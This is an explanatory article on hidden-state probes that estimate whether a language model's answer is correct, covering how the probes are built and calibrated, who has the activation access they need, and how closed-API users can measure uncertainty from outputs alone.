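# Who can use hidden-state uncertainty probes: access to model activations as a limit

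## What is a hidden-state uncertainty probe, and what access does it need?

A hidden-state uncertainty probe is a small classifier that reads a large language model's internal activations and estimates how likely the model's answer is to be right. Language models produce false statements (hallucinations) in the same fluent tone as true ones, so a probe gives each answer a score that a person or program can use to decide whether to trust, check or discard it. The probe needs the model's activations, which only whoever runs the model has.

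### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to every vector, drawing on earlier tokens. The vector for a given token after a given layer is called a hidden state, and "activations" is a looser word for the same numbers. Duan, Yang and Tam (2024), in *Do LLMs Know about Hallucination?*, used two sizes of Meta's Llama 2. The 7B model has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and the 13B model has 40 layers and hidden states of 5,120. Generating a hundred-token answer with the 7B model therefore produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers.

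After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state of the latest token into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For example, if the vocabulary had only two tokens, with logits of 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 0.88 and 0.12. The logarithm of such a probability is a logprob (here −0.13 for the likelier token). The model picks the next token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

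Those probabilities carry some information about confidence, but they mix up how likely a claim is to be true with how common its wording is. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example. OPT-6.7b, an older open-weight model, assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability of about 5 in 10 million and "The world is round and rotates" about 3 in 100 billion. The false sentence is shorter and presumably more familiar. A classifier that read the model's hidden states instead gave the first sentence a 0.03 chance of being true and the second 0.62. These figures come from a table of 17 example sentences, so they illustrate the problem but don't establish that the classifier solves it.

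### The formula

The standard probe is linear:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its matching weight and adds up the results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this form, with p as the probability that the answer is correct and a separate probe for each layer.

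Take a toy hidden state with three numbers, h = (0.5, −1.2, 2.0), weights w = (0.8, 0.3, −0.4) and b = 0.1. Then

w·h + b = 0.40 − 0.36 − 0.80 + 0.10 = −0.66

and σ(−0.66) ≈ 0.34. The probe puts the chance that the answer is correct at about one in three. Most of the doubt comes from the third number: had it been 0.5 instead of 2.0, the sum would have been −0.06 and p just under a half.

A real probe does the same with thousands of numbers, so for a hidden state of 4,096 numbers it has 4,097 parameters. Whether a high score means a correct or a hallucinated answer is a convention. For example, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) train theirs in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* so that a high p means a hallucinated answer.

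### How researchers build one

To train the probe, a researcher has the model answer questions with known answers and records its hidden state at one chosen layer and one chosen token as it answers each question. The researcher marks each answer correct or incorrect, then fits the probe's parameters w and b, normally by logistic regression, so that p is high for correct answers and low for incorrect ones. The language model's own weights stay frozen.

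The choice of layer matters, and no layer is always best. Azaria and Mitchell reasoned that the last layer mostly serves to produce the next token and that early layers extract low-level features of the text, which suggests using a layer in between. Mrykhin and Malykh found that the best layer is usually between the middle and the end of the network and varies with the model and dataset. The probe can use the activations at the last token of the answer or, before the model has written anything, at the last token of the question.

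Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *From Signals to Transfer* that 128 to 256 labelled examples gave most of the benefit, and that more elaborate classifiers added little over a linear one when the input was a hidden state. Probes did better when another language model had judged the correctness of the training answers than when the researchers had scored them by word overlap with a reference answer, so the labels deserve more care than the classifier. Performance dropped when they moved a probe to a different dataset, and dropped further when the type of task changed, so a good score on familiar questions can overstate how well a probe will do on new ones.

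SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations), an early example by Azaria and Mitchell, used a small neural network with three hidden layers instead of the standard linear probe, and started with statements instead of questions. The dataset had 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, most of them made by filling in a pattern from a table (for example, "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" and the same sentence with 34). Azaria and Mitchell fed each sentence to a model and recorded its activations at one of five layers. They trained the classifier on five topics and tested it on the sixth, to keep it from simply learning the subject matter. Averaged over topics, the best layer gave 71% accuracy for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, compared with about 50% for guessing.

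The model only read those sentences, though. On 245 statements that OPT-6.7b generated itself, which is much closer to real use, accuracy at the best layer was 64%. It rose to 71% after the researchers used 30% of those statements to choose a better cutoff between "true" and "false".

Correctness labels need an answer key. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, got rid of the answer key by training on a different target, semantic entropy, which measures how much the meanings of several sampled answers to one question differ. The calculation goes like this:

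1. Sample several answers to the same question, typically ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" land in one group.
3. Compute the entropy over the groups, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

If a model is asked for the capital of France ten times and every answer means Paris, the entropy H is 0. If four answers are Naples, three are Rome and three are Berlin, H is about 1.09 (with natural logarithms), and the model is probably guessing. The measure can't detect consistent errors, since a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times also scores 0.

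To train a probe for semantic entropy, Kossen and colleagues had the model answer each question once, choosing the most likely token at each step, and stored a hidden state from that answer. They then sampled ten more answers per question, computed the semantic entropy, and used a threshold to label each question high or low. They trained a logistic regression to predict that label from the stored hidden state alone. Once trained, the probe needs only one answer per question instead of eleven.

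They also checked that the probe was not relying on an accidental correlation. When they gave Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answers to its trivia questions, the model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its true semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data contained no such passages.

### Ranking and calibration

Such a score can be good in two different ways. One is ranking, which is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong answers get risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two right ones get 0.6 and 0.2. Of the four possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the detector ranks the wrong answer as riskier in three, so the AUROC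 is 0.75.

By this measure, Kossen and colleagues found that on familiar question sets, their probes did about as well as probes trained to predict correctness. On sets that neither kind had seen in training, their probes scored 2 to 10 points higher (on a scale where 100 is perfect), though sampling ten answers still did better than either. They explain this by saying that semantic entropy is a property of the model itself, while correctness depends on facts outside the model and on noisy labels. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments don't settle it.

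The other quality is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If a detector assigns 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about seventy should be right. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this by grouping answers with similar confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size. For example, if fifty answers have a confidence of 0.9 but only 70% are right, and another fifty have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% are right, the gaps are 0.2 and 0, and the ECE is 0.10.

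A detector can rank answers well but give poorly calibrated probabilities. Halving every score, for example, leaves the ranking unchanged but makes calibrated probabilities wrong. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), two types of probe on the same forecasting model ranked its forecasts about equally well, but one was persistently overconfident and the other was far better calibrated. The overconfident probe would be good enough for choosing the least certain tenth of answers to send to a human reviewer, but not for telling users that an answer is "80% likely to be correct".

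*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (Xi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that does well on calibration. It is the plain linear probe above, trained on 10,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA. It is used on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and it reads the hidden state at the last token before the answer begins. On Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, the probe had an ECE of 0.015 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the confidence the model stated in words when asked. Without further training, its ECE was 0.014 on EntityQuestions, another factual benchmark, but rose to between 0.07 and 0.08 on NQ-open and SimpleQA.

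In the same paper, when the model gave both right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe could barely tell them apart (AUROC 0.65). Choosing the answer with the top probe score worked about as well as a majority vote. So the probe mostly identifies which questions the model can answer, which is enough for deciding when to look something up but not much use for choosing the best of ten attempts.

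### Why a single pass is attractive

Running a probe adds almost no computation. A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, while a model of this size performs billions of operations for every token. Semantic entropy requires five to ten full answers instead of one, which Kossen and colleagues estimate increases computation five to ten times.

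In *Prediction of Prediction (PoP)*, Badu (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B took 24.1 milliseconds per token on its own, 24.4 with his hidden-state detector attached, and 120.5 with five-sample semantic entropy. These are one author's self-reported measurements, and his detector combines many layers, so a linear probe should need even less compute. Generating the samples in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the compute they require. A probe that reads the last token of the question gives its estimate before the model starts writing, so a system can decline the question or pass it to a stronger model with almost no compute spent.

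### What the probe needs access to

Researchers sort detectors by how much of the model they need. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenHalDet*, compared 16 of them under the usual headings:

- **Black-box access** covers output text only. Example: a user of a chat window asks the same question five times and compares the replies.
- **Gray-box access** adds some token probabilities. Example: an API returns the answer "Paris" along with a logprob of −0.05, which is a probability of 0.95.
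- **White-box access** covers weights and activations. Example: a researcher downloads Qwen3-14B and saves the hidden state at layer 24 for every answer.

The boundaries between access categories are a little fuzzy. Li and colleagues classify semantic entropy as gray-box because the original version weights answers by their probabilities, but Kossen and colleagues used a variant that counts the answers in each group and needs only their text.

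A hidden-state probe needs the model's activations both to fit w and b and to judge each answer. If a provider published the fitted weights of a probe for its closed model, outsiders still couldn't use it, because they would have no activations h to put into the formula. Xi and colleagues removed the need for activations at answer time. They used the probe's scores to rewrite the confidence figures in the model's own sampled answers, then fine-tuned a model on the result so that it states better-calibrated confidence in plain text. On unfamiliar question sets, this cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.542 to 0.113. But fitting the probe takes activations and fine-tuning takes the model's weights, so only someone with white-box access can use this method.

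An outsider also can't fit a probe on an open-weight model and apply it to a closed one. The sizes often differ, and a weight vector of 4,096 numbers from Llama 2 7B can't be multiplied with a hidden state of 5,120 numbers from the 13B version. OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B both use 4,096 numbers per layer, so the calculation would run, but the 17th number in one model has no particular relation to the 17th in the other.

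Hidden states can be translated between the two spaces. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the same neutral text through pairs of open-weight models, fitted a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's, and used it to transfer probes. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe, so where a native probe had an AUROC of 0.80, the transferred one would reach roughly 0.74 to 0.77. Their probes detected true statements and positive reviews, which differs somewhat from detecting a model's own mistakes. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) also reports some loss when transferring probes that pick out the important steps in a chain of reasoning. Fitting the map requires hidden states from both models, so this method can move a probe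 between open-weight models but not onto a closed model unless the provider does the fitting.

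## Who can run these probes today?

Anyone who has a model's weights and a machine large enough to run them can fit a probe and use it. Only the developer can do this for a closed model, but anyone who can pay for the hardware can do it for an open-weight model. That includes people who buy an open-weight model's answers from a hosting company, since they can download the same weights and recompute the hidden states afterwards.

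### Developers of closed models

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI control the software that runs their models, so they can read the hidden state at any layer and any token. To add an uncertainty probe, a developer would train one and build it into the serving software so that each answer comes with a score. This would need little training data, since a few hundred labelled questions give most of the benefit. The developer can also read hidden states from any point in the full chain of thought, which customers mostly don't see.

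The developer would probably have to fit a new probe for each new model. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on the raw hidden states of one open-weight model and tested it on another, for five pairs of models. The AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. When the classifier instead used how much the hidden states of an answer's tokens differ from one another, the AUROC rose to between 0.62 and 0.67. That was about as good as a simple score based on token probabilities (0.63) and worse than semantic entropy (about 0.75), neither of which needs training. A small update to the same model would presumably reduce a probe's accuracy less, but these experiments didn't test that.

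CHORD, the detector that Deng and colleagues built on this idea, is trained on several models and then works on a new one. It still needs the new model's hidden states for every answer it checks. It could save a developer some retraining, but it doesn't help anyone without access to those states.

Google DeepMind and Anthropic already have experience with probes on deployed models, and both have published work on using them to detect misuse. A probe for wrong answers would use the same activations and about as much compute, but it would be trained on answers labelled correct or incorrect instead of requests labelled harmful or harmless. The misuse work is good evidence that a provider can run a probe on live traffic, but it doesn't show that any provider runs one for uncertainty. Customers couldn't tell from the API, because a provider could use the score internally, for example to send hard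 questions to a stronger model, without returning it.

### People who run open-weight models themselves

Someone who runs an open-weight model can see its answer, its reasoning, the probability of every token in the vocabulary and all the activations. The main requirement is memory. Qwen3-14B has about 14 billion parameters, which take up 28 GB at the usual two bytes each and fit on one data-centre GPU with 80 GB of memory. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits (quantisation) cuts this to about 7 GB, which fits on many gaming PCs, but it slightly changes the model's hidden states and answers.

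Research software makes it easy to extract activations. In Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used Python library, one setting makes the model return its hidden states for every layer. Users should decide in advance which ones to keep, because storage needs vary widely. One hidden state of 4,096 numbers takes about 8 KB, so saving a single state for each of 10,000 questions takes about 82 MB. Saving every layer and every token of a hundred-token answer from Llama 2 7B takes about 26 MB, or 262 GB for all 10,000 questions.

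Software for serving many users at once is less convenient. vLLM, a popular example, is built for speed and normally returns text and logprobs, so reading a middle layer takes an extension or extra code. It is simpler to generate the answers with vLLM and recompute the hidden states later with the slower program, using the method described below for hosted models.

Researchers can also get activations without owning the hardware. NNsight is a Python library for reading and editing a model's activations while it runs. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a US research facility, runs NNsight code on its own machines, which hold large open-weight models. A researcher can therefore train a probe on a model too large for their own computer. The facility chooses which models to host and exists for research, so a company couldn't rely on it to score the answers it gives customers.

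### Customers of companies that host open-weight models

Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as Together AI, which run the models on their own GPUs and charge by the token. Customers get text, often with logprobs and the model's reasoning, but normally no activations. The host can read the activations, as a developer can, and could offer a probe score. Customers can also rent a machine and install the model themselves, which gives them the same access as someone who runs it at home.

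Customers who keep buying answers by the token can still run a probe, because the weights are public. A hidden state depends only on the model's weights and on the tokens up to that point. Chance plays a part only when the model picks its next token, and once the text exists those picks are fixed. So the customer can take the finished text and replay it:

1. Save the whole exchange in order: system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation), question, reasoning and answer.
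2. Turn it into the same sequence of tokens that the host used, including the markers that the model's chat format puts around each message.
3. Run that sequence once through a copy of the same weights, without generating anything, and save the hidden state at the probe's layer and token.
4. Put the hidden state into the probe's formula.

Replaying an answer through the model takes much less work than generating it. To generate a hundred-token answer, the model runs through its layers a hundred times, once per token. The replay processes all the tokens in one pass and can stop at the layer the probe reads. If the probe reads layer 24 of a 40-layer model, the customer can leave out the last 16 layers and load only about 60% of the weights.

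Errors in step 2 can go unnoticed because the same text can sometimes split into tokens in more than one way. A host that returns logprobs solves this problem because it lists each token with its logprob. The logprobs also help check the whole procedure. If the host reported −0.05 for a token and a full replay gives −0.06, the host and the replay probably used the same model and input. If the replay gives −2.3, the token's probability has dropped from 0.95 to 0.10. One such drop could be a fluke, but a whole answer full of them means that something is different.

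#### When the replay fails

One cause of differences between the host's and the customer's copies is quantisation. A host may run a 4-bit version to save money while the customer runs the 16-bit original. In the toy example from the previous section, the probe gave 0.34 for the hidden state (0.5, −1.2, 2.0). If rounding moved the third number to 1.9, the result would be 0.35, which hardly matters. Larger errors would matter more, and errors can build up over dozens of layers. The customer can reduce the problem by using the host's exact version, if the host discloses it, or by fitting the probe on replayed hidden states, so that the training data and the new answers go through the same copy. Even then, the probe uses hidden states from a model that is only very similar to the host's, and it works less well the more the two differ.

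Missing reasoning is a more serious problem. Every hidden state in a reasoning model's answer depends on the chain of thought before it. If the host leaves that out, the customer's copy processes the answer as if it came directly after the question, so its hidden states differ from those in the host's model. A summary doesn't fix this, because its tokens are different. The probe that Xi and colleagues tested reads the last token before the answer begins, so it would have no valid input. A probe that reads the last token of the question would still work, because the model hasn't started reasoning at that point.

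Hosts of open-weight models gain little by hiding a model's reasoning, since anyone can run the model and read it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* asks companies that host gpt-oss, the company's open-weight models, to return the raw chain of thought unless the customer opts out. OpenAI doesn't offer the raw chain of thought for the models it hosts itself. OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts, also includes reasoning in its responses by default.

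Some systems discard the reasoning from earlier turns before the model answers the next question. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes this behavior in the company's API. A customer who replays a conversation from such a system has to discard the same tokens.

The replay also fails when the customer doesn't know the model's full input. Users of a finished product, such as a shop's customer service chatbot, don't know the system prompt or which documents the product inserted before their question. Customers who call a host's API directly write the system prompt themselves, although the chat format may add a few lines such as the date. Users also can't replay a question if a company fine-tunes an open-weight model and doesn't publish the new weights, whatever the original model's licence allows.

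#### What it costs for a very large model

The largest open-weight models have about a trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take 1,000 GB and need at least thirteen GPUs with 80 GB each. In practice this means two servers with eight GPUs each, which have 1,280 GB in total and leave some room for the calculation. A 4-bit version takes 500 GB and fits on one server. The one-byte version also barely fits on one server if the probe reads a layer 60% of the way through the model and the replay skips the later layers.

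Many models of this size use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and uses around 32 billion per token. This cuts the computation a lot but not the memory, because the next token may need a different 32 billion.

At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per GPU, sixteen GPUs cost $48 an hour, or about $35,000 for a 30-day month. If they process 2,000 tokens a second, a cautious guess, they get through 7.2 million tokens an hour, or 7,200 exchanges of a thousand tokens at less than a cent each. Someone first has to download a terabyte of weights, which takes nearly three hours at 100 MB a second, and get the software working.

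A customer who wants to check a few thousand saved answers can rent the machines for an afternoon. Scoring every answer as it arrives means keeping the machines running all month, and a customer doing that might as well generate the answers on them too. Replaying saved answers is therefore best suited to audits, and to fitting a probe before deciding whether running the model is worthwhile.

### Customers of closed APIs

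A customer of a closed API can't replay anything, because there are no weights to download. Nor do the providers return activations. This is what the four main ones do return:

| Provider | Answer text | Logprobs | Reasoning text | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes on older models such as GPT-4o; partly on GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off; refused when the model reasons | Summary, plus an encrypted copy | No |
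| Google | Yes | Yes on Gemini 2.5 Flash; no on Gemini 3 models | Summary | No |
| Anthropic | Yes | Never offered | Summary | No |
| xAI | Yes | Setting exists, but had no effect on Grok 4.20 reasoning models; unclear for Grok 4.7 | Summary, plus an encrypted copy | No |

OpenAI has the most detailed documentation. *Create a model response*, the reference for its newer API, lists extra outputs that customers can request, such as web search sources, logprobs and encrypted reasoning. The list doesn't include activations or any kind of correctness score. Providers do sell embedding models, which turn a text into a vector, but these are separate models, so the vector isn't the hidden state of the chat model that wrote the answer.

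Sources conflict on which OpenAI models return logprobs. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference for its older API, still lists a setting that returns up to 20 likely tokens at each position, with a warning that support can differ for newer reasoning models. An article on the website of the technology publisher O'Reilly claims that OpenAI provides no logprobs for GPT-5 models. Developers in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* got mixed results. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives per token. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 returned the chosen token's logprob and one alternative, and gave a server error when one developer asked for two or more. Another developer later got GPT-5.4 to work with 20, but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

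These models can run with or without reasoning, and OpenAI accepts requests for logprobs only when reasoning is off. For models that always reason, the API rejects such requests with the message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". So the O'Reilly article is right about the original GPT-5 but wrong about some of its successors. The server errors look like bugs, since a deliberate refusal has its own error message.

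Customers therefore get less information from the more capable setting. In another thread on the same forum, *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used logprobs as a confidence signal for answers based on retrieved documents, but had to remove that feature after moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini. Staying with an older model works for now, since OpenAI still lists GPT-4o as available. However, OpenAI plans to shut down the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, along with GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, on 23 October 2026.

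Google offered logprobs and then withdrew them from its newer models within about a year. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced them in July 2025 for Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for developers. A user in the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later reported that requests to preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day but now failed with an error saying that the model doesn't support logprobs. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt, a developer on Google's forum, reported the same for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash, though Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned logprobs, and asked whether this was a bug. The reply was that this was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models". The O'Reilly article still credits Google with the top 20 logprobs, which fits only the older models.

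A reliability check that depends on an API's logprobs can break when the provider changes access to them. *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* describes almost a year of trying to use Gemini's logprobs, during which the feature came and went, worked on one of Google's two APIs and then the other, and needed new code after a software update. In *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*, a developer who tried to move to Google's newer Interactions API reports that it seems to leave out the logprobs settings.

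According to the O'Reilly article, Anthropic has never provided logprobs, and it used to return its models' full reasoning but now returns summaries for the newer ones.

xAI's case is harder to settle. The settings that Pydantic, a maker of Python tools, lists for xAI models include logprobs. But a note in *grok_api 0.1.6*, an unofficial program for calling the API, warns that Grok 4.20 reasoning models silently ignore the request. That is worse than an error message, because the customer gets a normal answer and may not notice that the logprobs are missing. xAI's *Reasoning* doesn't mention logprobs. It does specify that customers can't switch off reasoning on Grok 4.7, the newest model it covers, whereas they could on Grok 4.3. So if Grok 4.7 also ignores the request when it reasons, a customer has no other mode to fall back on.

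Providers have also restricted access to reasoning text, returning summaries instead of the original. Customers still pay for the reasoning. In an example from OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, 1,024 of a response's 1,186 output tokens are reasoning that the customer can't read. OpenAI and xAI also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which the customer can send back with the next question so that the model can continue from it. Only the provider can decrypt this copy, so customers can't use it to check an answer.

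Even the top 20 logprobs would be a poor replacement for activations. The model calculates each token's logit as a weighted sum of the entries in its final hidden state, so twenty logprobs give about twenty measurements of a vector with thousands of entries. All of them come from the last layer, while probes usually work best somewhat earlier. Logprobs carry information about errors, but using them is a different, cruder method.

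A closed-API customer who wants a hidden-state probe therefore has to persuade the provider to run it or grant special access, or else switch to an open-weight model.

### The price of switching to an open-weight model

The strongest open-weight models have generally trailed the strongest closed ones, so a user who switches to an open-weight model to run a probe will usually get more wrong answers but have a better idea of which answers are wrong. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on what the user does with the doubtful answers.

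Suppose a closed model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, an open-weight model gets 850, and a person has time to check 300 answers. With no signal about which of the closed model's answers to check, the person picks 300 at random and catches about 30 of the 100 errors. The other 700 answers contain 70 errors, or 10%. With the open-weight model, suppose the 300 answers with the lowest probe scores include 100 of the 150 errors. The remaining 700 then contain 50 errors, or about 7%. The less accurate model ends up with fewer errors because the probe scores direct the person to answers that are more likely to be wrong.

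These numbers are invented, and small changes to them can reverse the result. If the probe caught only 70 of the 150 errors, 11% of the remaining answers would be wrong and the closed model would do better. The comparison is also a bit unfair to the closed model, since its user could sample several answers to each question and check the questions where those answers differ. If nobody checks any answers and the user only needs as many right ones as possible, the probe doesn't help, and the more accurate model is the better choice.

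The gap also affects research, because outsiders can study probes only on open-weight models, and they tend to use fairly small ones. Deng and colleagues tested eight models, an unusually wide selection, and the largest was Llama 3.3 70B. A trillion-parameter model is about 14 times that size. A more capable model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are probably of a different kind and might be easier or harder for a probe to detect. Only the developers of the best closed models can test this on them.

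## How well can users of closed models measure uncertainty from outputs alone?

Users of closed models must estimate uncertainty from what the API returns, which is always text and sometimes logprobs. This works, but less well than a good probe. Only open-weight models allow a direct comparison, because researchers can run every kind of detector on them. Li and colleagues compared detectors on four small open-weight models and 17 datasets. On average, the best text-only detector had an AUROC of 0.66, the best detector using logprobs 0.70 and the best probe 0.75. Output-based methods need anywhere from no extra API calls per answer to fifty or more.

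### Sampling and comparing answers

A model that is guessing tends to give different answers when it gets the same question again. Several text-only detectors use this. SelfCheckGPT, a method from 2023, checks one main answer against a set of alternatives. One of the versions that Li and colleagues tested works like this:

1. Split the main answer into sentences.
2. Ask the same question five more times, at a temperature of 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of tokens.
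3. Use a small separate model to estimate, for each sentence, the probability that each of the five extra answers contradicts it.
4. Average the five probabilities for each sentence, and take the highest average as the risk score.

Suppose the answer is "The bridge opened in 1932. Its chief engineer was Peter Hall." If all five alternatives agree on the date, the contradiction probabilities for the first sentence might average 0.04. If those for the second sentence are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8, they average 0.70, which is also the score for the whole answer. The user can then see that the second sentence is the one to check.

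A second version of SelfCheckGPT replaces the contradiction check with BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. A simpler method, lexical similarity, measures how much wording the sampled answers share. It needs no second model, but it can give a high score to contradictory answers such as "She was born in 1932" and "She was born in 1923", which share nearly all their words. Semantic entropy, covered earlier, compares the sampled answers by meaning.

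These sampling methods need five to ten extra answers per question. Li and colleagues found that five extra answers from Llama 3.2 3B added an average of 224 tokens per question. Most sampling methods in their test took more than 430 seconds per 100 questions on one GPU, compared with 4.5 seconds for a score that reuses the logprobs of the original answer. Closed reasoning models cost more to sample because customers pay for the hidden reasoning in every answer. Five more responses like the example in OpenAI's guide would add about 5,900 tokens to check a 162-token answer.

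Sampling works best on short factual questions. On TriviaQA, the contradiction version of SelfCheckGPT had an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.92, depending on the model. On code generation, its AUROC was 0.55 to 0.63, probably because two correct programs can look very different. Like semantic entropy, the other sampling methods can't detect consistent errors.

*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) avoids the extra calls by running the finished answer through a separate open-weight embedding model and checking whether the resulting sequence of vectors looks more like those of correct or hallucinated texts. Wilson and Akrout report that this matches or beats detectors that use more resources on three datasets, although two of the test sets had only 32 and 100 entries.

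### Asking the model how confident it is

The cheapest text-only method takes one extra call, in which the user sends the question and answer back to the model and asks for a confidence between 0 and 1. Li and colleagues did this with replies of about three tokens and found an average AUROC of 0.61. Scores ranged from 0.83 for Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA to 0.50 for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

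It helps to ask a model about its confidence after it has answered rather than before. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* (Sam, Finzi and Kolter, 2025) measured the probability that a model replies "yes" to such a question. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the AUROC was 0.51 when the question came before the model's answer and 0.79 when it came after. For GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, it rose only from 0.50 to 0.59. More elaborate prompts didn't help two small Llama models on HaluEval, a hallucination dataset. Asking them to list their top three answers with confidences, or to reason step by step before giving a number, gave AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.50, about the same as guessing.

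Xi and colleagues found that stated confidence also tends to be poorly calibrated. A user can correct much of this with a few hundred labelled answers. If only 70% of the answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 are right, the user can treat 0.9 as 0.7. This doesn't improve the ranking of answers, though. If the model states 0.9 for nearly every answer, nearly every corrected score will be 0.7, which is accurate on average but doesn't help the user find the wrong answers.

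### Asking many follow-up questions

Sam and colleagues also tried asking about fifty questions instead of one and training a classifier on the replies. They call this method QueRE. They wrote some of the questions themselves and had GPT-4 generate 40 more. Examples are "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?" The method has three steps:

1. Send the original question, the model's answer and one follow-up question, and record the probability that the reply is "yes" rather than "no".
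2. Do the same for each of the other follow-up questions. This gives a list z of about fifty numbers.
3. Compute p = σ(β·z + b), where the weights β and the constant b come from training on answers labelled correct or incorrect.

This is the formula for a linear probe, with z in place of the hidden state h. Sam and colleagues also add the replies to the confidence questions above and, for questions with a fixed set of options, the probability of each option.

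The model's replies to the follow-up questions don't have to be honest or sensible for the classifier to use them. If a model more often says it can explain its answer when the answer is wrong, the classifier gives that question a negative weight. Replacing the follow-up questions with unrelated text also produced useful features, although the questions generally worked better.

#### What it costs

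QueRE asks about fifty follow-up questions per answer, each in a separate call. Each reply is a single token, but each call sends the original question and answer again, so checking a 300-token exchange takes about 15,000 input tokens. The calls can run in parallel. For Llama 3 8B on SQuAD, Sam and colleagues measured 0.89 seconds per answer and an AUROC of 0.95 with all fifty questions. With five to ten questions, they got an AUROC of about 0.90 in 0.17 seconds. Semantic entropy took 2.44 seconds and had an AUROC of 0.52.

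If the API doesn't return logprobs, the user can ask each yes-or-no question k times and use the share of "yes" replies as an estimate of the probability. With 50 questions and k = 10, that takes 500 calls per answer. The estimates are rough. If the true probability is 0.7, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 10), or about 0.14. But when Sam and colleagues simulated this for GPT-3.5 on HaluEval, the AUROC fell by less than two points.

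They also proved that with n labelled answers and k repeats, the error in the fitted weights scales as 1/√n + √n/k. The second term grows with n, so collecting more labelled answers eventually stops helping unless k grows too. Quadrupling the number of labelled answers, for example, requires doubling k to keep that term the same.

Models that always reason before replying can't answer in just one token. The customer would pay for some reasoning on each of the fifty questions, which could make the method more expensive than sampling.

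#### Does it beat a hidden-state probe?

Methods that use only a model's outputs can sometimes measure uncertainty better than a hidden-state probe. Sam and colleagues compared QueRE, an outputs-only method, with a linear classifier trained on the hidden state at the last token, using Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. On two open-ended question datasets, SQuAD and Natural Questions, QueRE had an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.96, compared with 0.65 to 0.71 for the probe. On five datasets where the model chooses from a fixed set of answers, the probe was ahead in 9 of 15 comparisons. Its biggest lead was on a hate speech dataset, where it had an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00, compared with 0.79 to 0.86 for QueRE.

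One reason to be cautious about the large win on open-ended questions is that the probe may have been weak. Li and colleagues trained a small neural network on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B and got an AUROC of 0.89 on a later version of SQuAD. They used different questions and labelled answers differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but their result suggests that a probe can do better than 0.70.

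Second, QueRE runs the model about fifty more times, while the probe uses only the original run. A developer could also ask the follow-up questions and read the hidden states while the model replies. Since the model computes the probability of "yes" from those hidden states, they contain at least as much information as the reply. So QueRE can beat a particular probe, but someone with white-box access can always use QueRE as well.

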